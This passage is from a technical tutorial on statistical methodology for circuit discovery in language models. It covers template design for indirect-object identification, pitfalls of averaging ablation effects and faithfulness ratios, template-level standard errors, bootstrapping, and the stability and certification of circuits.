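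In their study of heads and late neurons, Neo and colleagues tried to avoid this by drawing passages from the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text. Each of their sets of top passages came from at least two parts of the collection. They warn that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly to only one kind of text.

#### What each kind of prompt misses

Templates have known right and wrong answers and make it easy to build matched counterfactuals. But they can't show what a component does outside the task, or how often such a task comes up in practice.

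Ordinary text can reveal both, but it makes causes harder to separate because wording, topic and answer all change together. There is usually no obvious wrong answer, so the researcher can't use the logit difference and has to measure changes in the whole output. Rare constructions may hardly appear. A sensible plan is to measure the effect on the task with templates, then use text from several sources to check the description of the component.

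### A worked design for IOI

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that head 9.9 matters for IOI in the population defined above. The design below uses eight templates from Wang and colleagues and one new template. [X] and [Y] are the two names, and [S] is whichever name is repeated.

| Template | Use |
|---|---|
| When [X] and [Y] got a [object] at the [place], [S] decided to give it to | exploring |
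| After [X] and [Y] went to the [place], [S] gave a [object] to | exploring |
| While [X] and [Y] were working at the [place], [S] gave a [object] to | exploring |
| Then, [X] and [Y] had a lot of fun at the [place]. [S] gave a [object] to | exploring |
| Then, [X] and [Y] were thinking about going to the [place]. [S] wanted to give a [object] to | exploring |
| Friends [X] and [Y] found a [object] at the [place]. [S] gave it to | exploring |
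| The [place] [X] and [Y] went to had a [object]. [S] gave it to | reserved |
| Then, [X] and [Y] had a long argument, and afterwards [S] said to | reserved |
| At the [place], [X] met [Y]. Later, [S] handed a [object] to | reserved |

The reserved templates differ from the others in structure. One puts the names inside a description of the place, one has no object, and the new one doesn't join the names with "and", so it would expose a mechanism that works only when the two names form a pair.

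The researcher chooses 60 first names, arranges them in 30 pairs and sets 10 pairs aside. Every template is filled with each pair, using each name as the recipient, both name orders, and versions with and without the opening sentence "It was raining that day." This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts for each pair in each template.

| | 20 name pairs for exploring | 10 reserved name pairs |
|---|---|---|
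| 6 templates for exploring | 960 prompts | 480 prompts |
| 3 reserved templates | 480 prompts | 240 prompts |

The researcher explores with the 960 prompts in the top left and reserves the other 1,200 until the claim is final. Because the reserved prompts include new names in familiar templates and familiar names in new templates, the researcher can trace a later failure to the new names or the new templates.

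The main counterfactual repeats the other name, replacing "John gave" with "Mary gave". Every such counterfactual is already in the set, so the researcher can run each prompt once, save the outputs and pair them afterwards. A second counterfactual uses a third name, as in "Alice gave", which removes the repetition without making the other name the right answer.

Every name, place and object in the prompts should be a single token, and every object should begin with a consonant sound so that "a" is the correct article. No template should start with a name, because GPT-2 encodes a word at the beginning of a text differently from the same word after a space.

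To see what head 9.9 does outside IOI, the researcher would also ablate it on passages from several kinds of text, and read both a random sample of positions and the positions where the ablation has the largest effect.

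## Averaging effects without hiding the differences

Ablating head 9.9 on the 960 exploration prompts of the IOI design gives 960 drops in logit difference. Researchers usually summarize these by their mean, which works well when the drops are similar, but very different sets of drops can have the same mean.

### What the mean leaves out

This example uses three invented heads. Ablating the "rare" head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on a tenth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest. Ablating the "steady" head lowers it by 0.2 on every prompt. Ablating the "two-way" head lowers it by 1.0 on half of the prompts and raises it by 1.0 on the other half.

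| Summary | Rare head | Steady head | Two-way head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Median drop | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Share of prompts with an effect above 0.1 in either direction | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The mean measures how much the model would lose per prompt, on average, if the head were ablated across the whole population. A researcher who wants to delete heads to make a model smaller needs this number, and by this measure losing the rare head would hurt performance as much as losing the steady head. The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. If the rare head's trigger appeared in 30% of the prompts instead of 10%, its mean drop would be 0.6, even though the head itself would be the same.

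The median describes a typical prompt. It correctly shows that the rare head usually does nothing, but it doesn't reveal the prompts where the head matters a lot. It is also a poor summary of the two-way head. The median of 0 is the midpoint between −1 and 1, but no prompt has that effect, and adding a single prompt with a drop of 1 would move the median to 1.

The mean absolute effect ignores the sign of each effect before averaging, so helpful and harmful effects can't cancel. It measures how strongly a head influences the answer in either direction, but it also counts estimation errors as influence. For example, if a head has no effect, but an attribution method estimates its effect with normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the mean of many estimates would be close to 0, while the mean absolute effect would be about 0.4.

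The share of prompts affected measures how often the head matters. It requires a threshold for counting a prompt as affected, which the researcher should choose in advance and report. The share is most useful together with the mean drop on the affected prompts. For the rare head, these are 10% and 2.0, and multiplying them gives the overall mean of 0.2.

To learn why the effect varies, the researcher has to go beyond these numbers and break the results down by the features that vary in the prompt set. If the two-way head always copied the first of two names, for example, the mean effect would be 1 for one name order and −1 for the other. If the rare head responded to only one of ten templates, the means by template would be nine zeros and a 2.0.

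When templates have different numbers of prompts, the larger templates also count for more in the overall mean. Suppose one template has 600 prompts with a mean drop of 1.0, and two others have 200 prompts each with a mean drop of 0.1. The mean over prompts is 0.64, but the mean over templates is 0.40. If the first template has more prompts only because it was easier to fill, the mean over templates is the better summary.

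In an early example from image recognition, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that removing one unit barely changed a network's overall accuracy but damaged its accuracy on particular classes (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*). This can happen because overall accuracy averages over all classes. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on only five of them, overall accuracy falls by 0.15 points.

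#### Averages decide what enters a circuit

The choice of summary also affects which components a researcher finds. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the standard procedure averages each edge's score over all prompts, then keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. Because the averaging comes before the absolute value, an edge that behaves like the two-way head scores 0 and is left out of the circuit. If the researcher took absolute values first, the same edge would score 1.0, five times the score of an edge that behaves like the steady head.

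Both orders are valid. Averaging effects across prompts before taking absolute values finds the edges that account for the model's overall preference for the right answer, while taking absolute values first finds the edges that influence individual answers. But a component missing from a circuit found in the usual way, by averaging first, may still have opposite effects on different prompts that cancel out in the average.

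### Dividing by the baseline

Researchers often report an effect as a fraction of the model's original score, because a drop of 1 means more when the logit difference starts at 2 than when it starts at 10. With several prompts, they can calculate this fraction for each prompt and average the results, or divide the average effect by the average original score. These two methods can give very different answers.

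| Prompt | Logit difference before ablation | Drop | Drop as a fraction of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mean | 2.68 | 0.83 | 3.5 |

The mean of the ratios is 3.5, which would mean that the ablation removes 350% of the behaviour. The ratio of the means is 0.83/2.68, or about 0.31. Prompt C causes nearly all of the gap between the two. Its drop is the smallest of the three, but the model barely favoured the right answer before the ablation, so dividing by that small starting value gives a very large ratio.

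Writing b for the starting value on each prompt and d for the drop shows how the two summaries are related:

Σd / Σb = Σ (b/Σb) × (d/b).

The ratio of the means is therefore an average of the single-prompt ratios, weighted by each prompt's starting value. Prompts A and B each get about 49.7% of the weight, and prompt C gets 0.6%. The mean of the ratios weights all three prompts equally.

The same choice arises with faithfulness, where the denominator, or baseline, is the difference between the full model's scores on the original and counterfactual prompts. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the circuit's changes in score over all prompts and dividing by the sum of the baselines, and they say that Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues do the same. One reason they give is that this keeps a tiny baseline from dominating the result. The other is that it matches how the search scores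 edges. Averaging gradient-based edge scores over prompts is equivalent to scoring each edge by its effect on the model's total behaviour, so it makes sense to judge the resulting circuit by how much of that total it reproduces.

This summary can also hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the baseline is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's score changes by 6 on one and by 2 on the other, the sums give 8/8, a perfect faithfulness of 1, even though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. Reporting the average absolute error (here 2, or half the mean baseline) alongside faithfulness would reveal this.

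Averaging first doesn't help either when the baseline is close to zero for a whole set of prompts. Rai and colleagues had this problem with a version of entity binding that identifies two boxes by their colours. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got only 57% of these prompts right, and its score on them was almost the same as its score on the counterfactuals. The circuit found on these prompts had a faithfulness of 0.57 on them, while a circuit found on prompts with lettered boxes had a faithfulness of 2.49. When they resampled the test prompts, two estimates for the same circuit could differ by about 1.2, so they excluded the comparison from their transfer results. For every variant they kept, the corresponding figure was below 0.22.

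### Why faithfulness varies between prompts

A circuit can have good average faithfulness and still score very poorly on some prompts. Miller and colleagues pointed this out for circuits found by averaging edge scores. To test whether this happens because the averaged circuit suits some prompts better than others, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt from that prompt alone, but faithfulness still varied greatly.

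Their main example uses subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]" and circuits of about 826 edges. Faithfulness was close to the ideal value of 1 for most prompts, but for one it was about 20 away. On that prompt, a circuit of only 31 edges came within 0.27 of the ideal, but adding more edges raised the distance to around 80 at one point.

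A circuit should generally become a better copy of the model as it gains edges, so the early success was probably an accident. Testing on one prompt checks the circuit's output at only one point, and a poor copy can match the model there by chance. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues gave each circuit the worst score found at its size or any larger size they tested.

With this stricter score, prompts with small baselines tended to have the worst faithfulness. But these prompts also tended to have smaller gaps between the circuit's output and the full model's output when the gap wasn't divided by anything. The very poor scores therefore came mainly from dividing by a number close to zero, not from large differences between the outputs of the circuits and the model.

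#### Why weak prompts do worse

Division doesn't fully explain the pattern. If a circuit of a given size missed the same fraction of the behaviour on every prompt, the gap would shrink in proportion to the baseline and faithfulness would stay the same. Wu and colleagues found instead that on prompts where the model's preference is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. They call this selective contribution scaling.

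The invented example below assumes that contributions simply add up, and that the circuit contains only the important edges.

| | Strong prompt | Weak prompt | Prompt with a near-zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of edges in the circuit | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Contribution of edges left out | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| Baseline (full model) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Faithfulness | 0.91 | 0.60 | 21 |
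| Gap between circuit and model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The absolute gap between the circuit and the full model is larger on the strong prompt, but faithfulness is best there. On the weak prompt, the minor edges make up a larger share of the total, so leaving them out worsens faithfulness more. In the last column, the two groups of edges almost cancel in the full model, so a gap no larger than the one on the weak prompt produces a faithfulness of 21.

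#### How far the explanation goes

Wu and colleagues checked these relationships across all their templates for agreement, IOI and greater-than, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The general pattern held, with exceptions among very small circuits, but many of the correlations weren't statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to templates on which the circuits were already faithful for every prompt, leaving little variation to explain.

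The relationship between the gap and the baseline was less simple on greater-than, where the gap first grew with the baseline and then shrank. The analysis left out prompts beyond the first 70% of the range of baselines, which makes a positive correlation easier to find. The case that small baselines produce the most extreme scores is still convincing, but baseline size is a weaker explanation for the ordinary variation between, say, 0.6 and 0.9.

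They call this variation between prompts "largely benign", which is reasonable for circuits found on the same prompt or the same template. But a circuit from another template can fail to reproduce the model's behavior. In the case where a borrowed circuit pushed GPT-2 small towards singular verbs, the full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones. The circuit found on that same prompt favored plural verbs by 0.07, a gap of 0.05 from the full model. The borrowed circuit favored singular verbs by 0.22, a gap of 0.34. Because the model's preference was weak, a bad ratio alone would leave some doubt about whether the circuit had failed, but a gap nearly three times as large as the preference is hard to dismiss.

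It therefore makes sense to report the gap in its original units next to any ratio, and to plot both against the baseline. If the ratios are extreme only where the baseline is tiny, and the gaps there are small, the circuit is probably fine. If the gaps there are also large, the circuit is missing something on those prompts.

### A good average can combine two mechanisms

So far, the averages have made a component or circuit look less important or less faithful than it is. An average can also look good and still mislead, as Rai and colleagues showed by deliberately mixing two tasks. They replaced half of a set of addition prompts with entity-binding prompts and searched for a circuit as if the mixture were a single task, using the same settings as in their transfer tests. They then tested the circuit on new prompts from each task. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

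| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for adding numbers fails at tracking objects in boxes, and vice versa, so the two tasks depend on different parts of the model. But the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

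The search had combined parts of the two specialised circuits. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search could combine them because the specialised circuits contained more edges than the tasks required. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition.

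#### Merged or lost

Averaging can easily hide differences between tasks. Suppose one edge scores 1.0 on addition and 0 on entity binding, and another does the reverse. Over an even mixture of the two tasks, both average 0.5. If the cutoff for including an edge in the circuit is 0.2, both are included, but their averages don't show that the two edges never affect the same prompt.

If only a tenth of the prompts were addition, the first edge would average 0.1 and miss the cutoff. Averaging therefore merges common mechanisms with others and can drop rare ones entirely. Rai and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the proportions of IOI and sequence continuation prompts in GPT-2 small. A circuit found on sequence continuation alone did worse on IOI than the counterfactual baseline. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit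 found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful. Here, the circuit included almost all of a mechanism that fewer than half of the prompts needed.

#### Does the method matter?

With EAP-IG, the mixing result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair. Every evenly mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, whereas specialised circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. With the cruder EAP, the result held for seven of nine combinations. One exception was the pair in the table above, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding because the search had mostly found the addition circuit.

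Rai and colleagues also tested one pair of tasks, IOI and sequence continuation in GPT-2 small, by ablating every edge instead of estimating the effects from gradients. The mixed circuit scored 0.84 and 0.46 on the two tasks, while each specialised circuit scored only 0.14 or −0.15 on the other task. Merging is therefore not just an artefact of gradient estimates. It doesn't happen in every mixture, but a high faithfulness score doesn't rule it out.

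Breaking the results down by task wouldn't reveal the mixture either. The mixed circuit is faithful on both addition and entity binding, so testing it on each task separately would seem to confirm it. To expose the mixture, researchers can find a circuit for each task and test it on the other, as in the transfer tests between variants. But they have to know where to divide the prompts, and in a real task the boundary between two mechanisms may not follow any feature they thought of.

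### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose letting the attribution scores suggest the division. Their method, which they call data-driven circuit discovery, adds a grouping step before the usual search. In the version they tested, it works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Record only whether each edge is in the set.
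3. Compress each prompt's record, which covers between about ten thousand and a million edges, into 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to put prompts with similar numbers into the same group.
5. Average the edge scores within each group and find one circuit per group in the usual way.
6. Test every group's circuit on new prompts.

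The circuits would differ somewhat by chance however the prompts were divided. Rai and colleagues therefore divided the same prompts at random into groups the same sizes as the clusters. The clusters are informative only if their circuits differ more systematically than those of the random groups.

#### Separating different tasks

In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the method had no access to task labels. In GPT-2 small, the mixture of IOI and sequence continuation prompts split into seven clusters, four of IOI prompts and three of sequences. The circuits from the sequence clusters had high faithfulness on sequences and near-zero faithfulness on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. Random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both, as the deliberately mixed circuits had.

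#### Separating variants of one task

The results within a task were less clear. Rai and colleagues focused on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven pairs.

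For the other 129 pairs, whose circuits transferred in one or both directions, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. This is partly what we would hope for, since there is no boundary to find when two variants use the same mechanism. But the method may have missed a boundary in some of the pairs that transferred in only one direction.

Even the successful results within a task used prior knowledge of the number of variants. An automatic rule chose the number of clusters for mixtures of different tasks, but within a task it typically chose about ten when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which a researcher who doesn't know how many mechanisms to expect couldn't do. The random groups used the same number, so comparing them with the clusters was still fair.

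#### What a cluster means

A clean separation between clusters doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, addition prompts in symbols ("10 + 50 =") and in words ("What is the addition of 20 and 40?") fell into two entirely separate clusters. The circuits for the two variants shared only 35% of their edges. But when Rai and colleagues ran each circuit on the other variant, its faithfulness was at most 0.03 lower than that of the variant's own circuit. The clusters reflected a difference in scores that had almost no effect on how well the circuits worked.

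The method can also miss a difference, because its second step discards the sign of each score. An edge that behaves like the two-way head, helping on half of the prompts and hurting on the other half, would look the same on both halves, so the method could only separate the halves using other edges. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step, so keeping the signs may not make the results much worse. Any errors in the attribution scores also carry over to the clusters. Rai and colleagues judged the circuits by their faithfulness scores on single prompts, which are the scores most vulnerable to near-zero baselines.

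Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis. To test one, a researcher would read the prompts in the cluster, work out what they have in common, and write new prompts with and without that feature. A simpler approach is to sort the prompts by the size of a head's effect and look for what the top ones share, but that shared feature also needs testing on new prompts. With enough features to choose from, something will usually distinguish the top prompts from the rest by chance.

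## How many prompts are needed and how certain the result is

Suppose ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on average over a set of IOI prompts. Another researcher who writes a new set for the same population will get a somewhat different mean. The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean over many such sets, so it measures how far one study's mean is likely to be from the population's average effect. It often depends much more on the number of templates than on the number of prompts.

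### Prompts within templates

Prompts from one template resemble each other, so their effects usually do too. We can write the drop on prompt j of template t as

drop = μ + a_t + e_tj.

Here μ is the average effect in the population, a_t is the deviation of the template's average from μ, and e_tj is the deviation of the prompt's effect from its template's average. The standard deviation of a_t, written σ_b, measures variation between templates, and the standard deviation of e_tj, written σ_w, measures variation within a template.

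Now average the drops over T templates with m prompts each. Because μ is a constant, it adds no variance. The mean of T independent template deviations has variance σ_b²/T, and the mean of T × m independent prompt deviations has variance σ_w²/(T × m). Adding the two gives

variance of the mean = σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(T × m),

and the standard error is its square root. Every new prompt shrinks the second term, but only new templates shrink the first.

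Suppose σ_b is 0.4 and σ_w is 0.5. With 1,000 prompts from one template, the standard error is √(0.16 + 0.00025) = 0.40. With 200 prompts from ten templates, it is √(0.016 + 0.00125) = 0.13.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.07 |

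Ten prompts, each from a different template, give half the error of 1,000 prompts from one template. A researcher with the 1,000 prompts would probably not notice the problem, because σ_b can't be estimated from one template. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the drops by √1,000 and gives 0.016, which is correct for a claim about that template but 25 times too small for a claim about the task.

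With several templates, the simplest correct method is to average the drops within each template and treat those averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √T gives a standard error that includes both terms. When T is small, the 95% interval needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96, such as 2.26 for ten templates or 2.57 for six. The IOI design has six exploration templates with 160 prompts each, so with the same values of σ_b and σ_w its standard error would be 0.16. A mean drop of 1.0 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 1.42, even with 960 prompts in total.

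That design also uses the same 20 pairs of names in every template. If some names produce larger effects wherever they appear, the prompts aren't independent within a template, and the variance gains a third term, the variance between name pairs divided by 20. If the standard deviation were 0.3 between name pairs and 0.4 for the rest of the variation within templates, the standard error would rise from 0.16 to 0.18.

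#### Planning the number of templates

A small pilot can supply rough values for the formula. The average variance within templates estimates σ_w². The variance of the template averages, minus σ_w²/m, estimates σ_b². To reach a standard error s, the researcher then needs

T = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/s².

For s = 0.1 in the running example, this means 18 templates with 20 prompts each, or 21 templates with five each. The second plan needs three more templates but only 105 prompts instead of 360.

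Which plan takes less effort depends on how hard it is to write a template. If writing one new template takes as much effort as running c extra prompts, the best number of prompts per template is √c × σ_w/σ_b, which is 12.5 for c = 100. Running hundreds of prompts per template makes sense only if templates are very hard to write or the results barely differ between them.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

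Psychologists have faced this problem too. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised experiments that tested many people on a small selection of words or sentences. The statistics allowed for differences between people but treated the words as a fixed effect, as if no other words were of interest. A significant result therefore implied only that new participants would probably respond in the same way to the same words, but the researchers drew conclusions about language in general. Clark argued that this had led to serious errors in well-known work on semantic memory. He recommended choosing words systematically and using statistics that treat both people and words as samples.

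An ablation study usually tests one model, which gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt. All of the sampling uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of prompts, and Clark's colleagues left this kind of uncertainty, the variation in language materials, out of their analyses. To support a claim about IOI, the analysis has to treat the templates as a sample of the possible templates.

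The templates are rarely a random sample, though. Researchers write templates that come easily to mind, and often borrow from earlier papers. If the borrowed templates all share some feature, such as joining the two names with "and", the standard error leaves out the variation that templates without that feature would have added, so it is more of a lower limit on the uncertainty.

### The bootstrap

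The formula above works for a mean. Medians, ratios and whole circuits often have no convenient formula, but a researcher can estimate their uncertainty with the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new datasets by resampling the one at hand. For one component and a claim about one template, it works as follows:

1. Measure the drop on each of the n prompts.
2. Draw n of these drops at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
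3. Calculate the mean, or whatever summary the study reports.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

This needs no further runs of the model.

When the claim covers several templates, the researcher should draw whole templates in step 2 and keep all the prompts from each one drawn. Suppose three templates with 300 prompts each have mean drops of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2. If we resample individual prompts, each template still supplies about a third of every resample, so the overall mean stays close to 0.8. If we resample templates, some draws contain the third template twice or not at all, and the mean ranges from 0.2 to 1.2. This wider spread is the relevant one if the researcher might have written three other templates.

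The template bootstrap understates the standard error when there are few templates, by about 18% with three and 5% with ten. With only one template, every draw is identical, so the estimated standard error is zero.

#### Resampling a whole circuit

For a circuit, the researcher repeats the entire search on each resample, including averaging the scores and choosing the edges. The share of the resulting circuits that contain a particular edge shows how much that edge depends on the choice of prompts, and the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits measures how stable the circuit is overall. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, so an overlap of 0.56 means that they have about 72% in common.

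The average overlap can hide two distinct groups of resamples. If half of the resamples give one circuit and half give another, with overlaps of 0.95 within each half and 0.30 between them, the average is about 0.62. Moderate instability across all the resamples could produce the same average. Plotting all the overlaps helps distinguish this from two stable circuits.

### How stable circuits are in practice

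Méloux and colleagues applied this test to EAP-IG circuits for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They resampled each dataset 100 times with the bootstrap. In separate experiments, they generated new datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the mean overlap between circuits for the eight combinations of task and model they report.

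| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
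| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Under the bootstrap, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small meets it, and in their other experiments with the same settings, the circuit for that task had a single edge. Without that result, the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50. Circuits were more stable in GPT-2 small than in the two larger models, which is a bad sign for extending these methods to even larger models. Instruction tuning had no systematic effect on stability.

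#### Why the bootstrap gives the lowest overlap

A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets, so the first two columns should be similar. The gap may come from the prompts. For IOI and greater-than, Méloux and colleagues used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator, and the two experiments probably took their prompts from different sources. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits from the bootstrap gave a different prediction from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. For agreement, where they used only a generator, these error rates were similar in the two experiments, and the overlaps were also closer. We therefore can't attribute the low bootstrap average to resampling alone.

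The high error rates also limit what the study can show about faithful circuits. The search started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until they connected the input to the output. Many of the final circuits had fewer than 30 edges and reproduced the model poorly. Larger, more faithful circuits might be more or less stable than these.

#### A disagreement about paraphrases

Of the three experiments by Méloux and colleagues, paraphrasing the prompts gave the highest average overlap, 0.799 in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published at ICML in 2026. That average covers only five combinations, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. On those same five, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets, so the order doesn't change. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can produce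 dramatically different circuits, and *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites it in much the same way.

The citations overstate the result, but the underlying claim may still be right. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits that each averaged over a whole dataset, and an average over many wordings can be stable even if the circuit changes from one wording to another. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts and found that these differed by template. The evidence for separate template circuits is this experiment, not the study they cite.

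#### Choices that change the circuit

The circuit also depends on how the researcher searches for it. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the same prompts, changing the scoring method, the way of combining an edge's scores, or the replacement. They then compared each circuit with a median circuit for the seven. On the greater-than task, the overlaps ranged from 0.086 to 1. Yet six of the seven circuits had error rates of 19% or 20%, so the error rate is not a basis for choosing among those six.

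Taking the median of an edge's scores instead of their sum lowered the overlap with the median circuit from 0.57 to 0.09 on the greater-than task, but raised it from 0.18 to 1.00 on IOI. A bootstrap with fixed settings does not capture any of this variation.

Varying all the settings together in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which between them used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. A handful of edges, including the one from head 9.9 directly to the output, appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. About half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%, so a claim about one of the few recurring edges is much safer than a claim about the exact circuit.

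In a last test on GPT-2 small, they replaced the counterfactual prompt with noise added to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. More noise generally made the circuits less faithful and less alike. Beyond an amplitude of 0.5, the circuits became more alike again but performed badly, so stability is not evidence that a circuit is right. They suggest an amplitude of about 0.2 as a stress test for this model, since it exposes unstable edges without hurting the circuit's performance much.

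### Real variation and estimation error

Part of the variation in attribution scores is estimation error, and the scores vary more between prompts, relative to their means, than exact effects do. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP scores in GPT-2 small generally had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact effects, but the means were proportionally smaller still.

Extra prompts can't correct a systematic error in EAP scores. Suppose an edge's exact effects have a mean of 1.0 across prompts from one template, while its EAP scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.36. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the mean score is only about 0.01, but the mean score is still less than a third of the true mean effect. If EAP shrank every edge's effect by the same factor, it would still rank the edges correctly. But if another edge has a true mean effect of 0.7 and a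 mean score of 0.5, EAP will wrongly rank it above the first edge, however many prompts the researcher adds.

A researcher can separate real variation from estimation error by ablating a few dozen components exactly on some of the same prompts. The spread of the exact effects is real variation, and the difference between each estimated score and the matching exact effect is estimation error.

#### A steadier gradient estimate

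Wu and colleagues reduce part of this error with conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, the refinement of EAP-IG that they used to compare templates. Both methods move the input from the counterfactual to the original prompt in K small steps. Let a_k be the component's activation at step k, and g_k the gradient of the model's score with respect to it. Then

EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_(K−1))/K

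CEAP score = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_(K−1)(a_K − a_(K−1)).

EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moved during that step. For example, suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, with gradients of 2 and 10. EAP-IG uses the average gradient and gives 1.0 × 6 = 6. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8, which is closer to the real change because the steep gradient applied only to a short stretch.

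Wu and colleagues also prove that CEAP ranks components correctly when the output is a plain sum of their separate contributions, which EAP-IG doesn't always do. Real models are more complicated, so they tested the method on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, keeping templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the four sets at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were similarly faithful.

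Four sets give only six pairs. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues used, so the advantage may differ at ordinary settings. Each comparison stayed within a template, so the result doesn't cover variation between templates.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

The bootstrap describes how circuits vary over random resamples. Anani and colleagues instead try to guarantee that no small change to the prompt set, even the worst one, would alter the decision about an edge. Their procedure can use any search method:

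1. Delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability p.
2. Search for a circuit on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000 runs).
4. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise leave it undecided. Undecided edges stay out of the circuit.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, they used 100 prompts, p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90. Suppose someone then replaces nine of the prompts. Any run that deletes all nine gives the same circuit as before, and this happens with probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63. At most 37% of runs can change, so an edge that appeared in more than 90% of them must still appear in more than 53%. With ten replacements, the limit would fall just below half. In general, the guarantee covers

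r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p

insertions, deletions or substitutions, rounded down.

The proof establishes only that a majority of runs would still agree with the certified decision, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that the decision stays the same. If a researcher repeated the procedure on the altered prompts, an edge with 53% agreement would miss the 90% threshold and become undecided.

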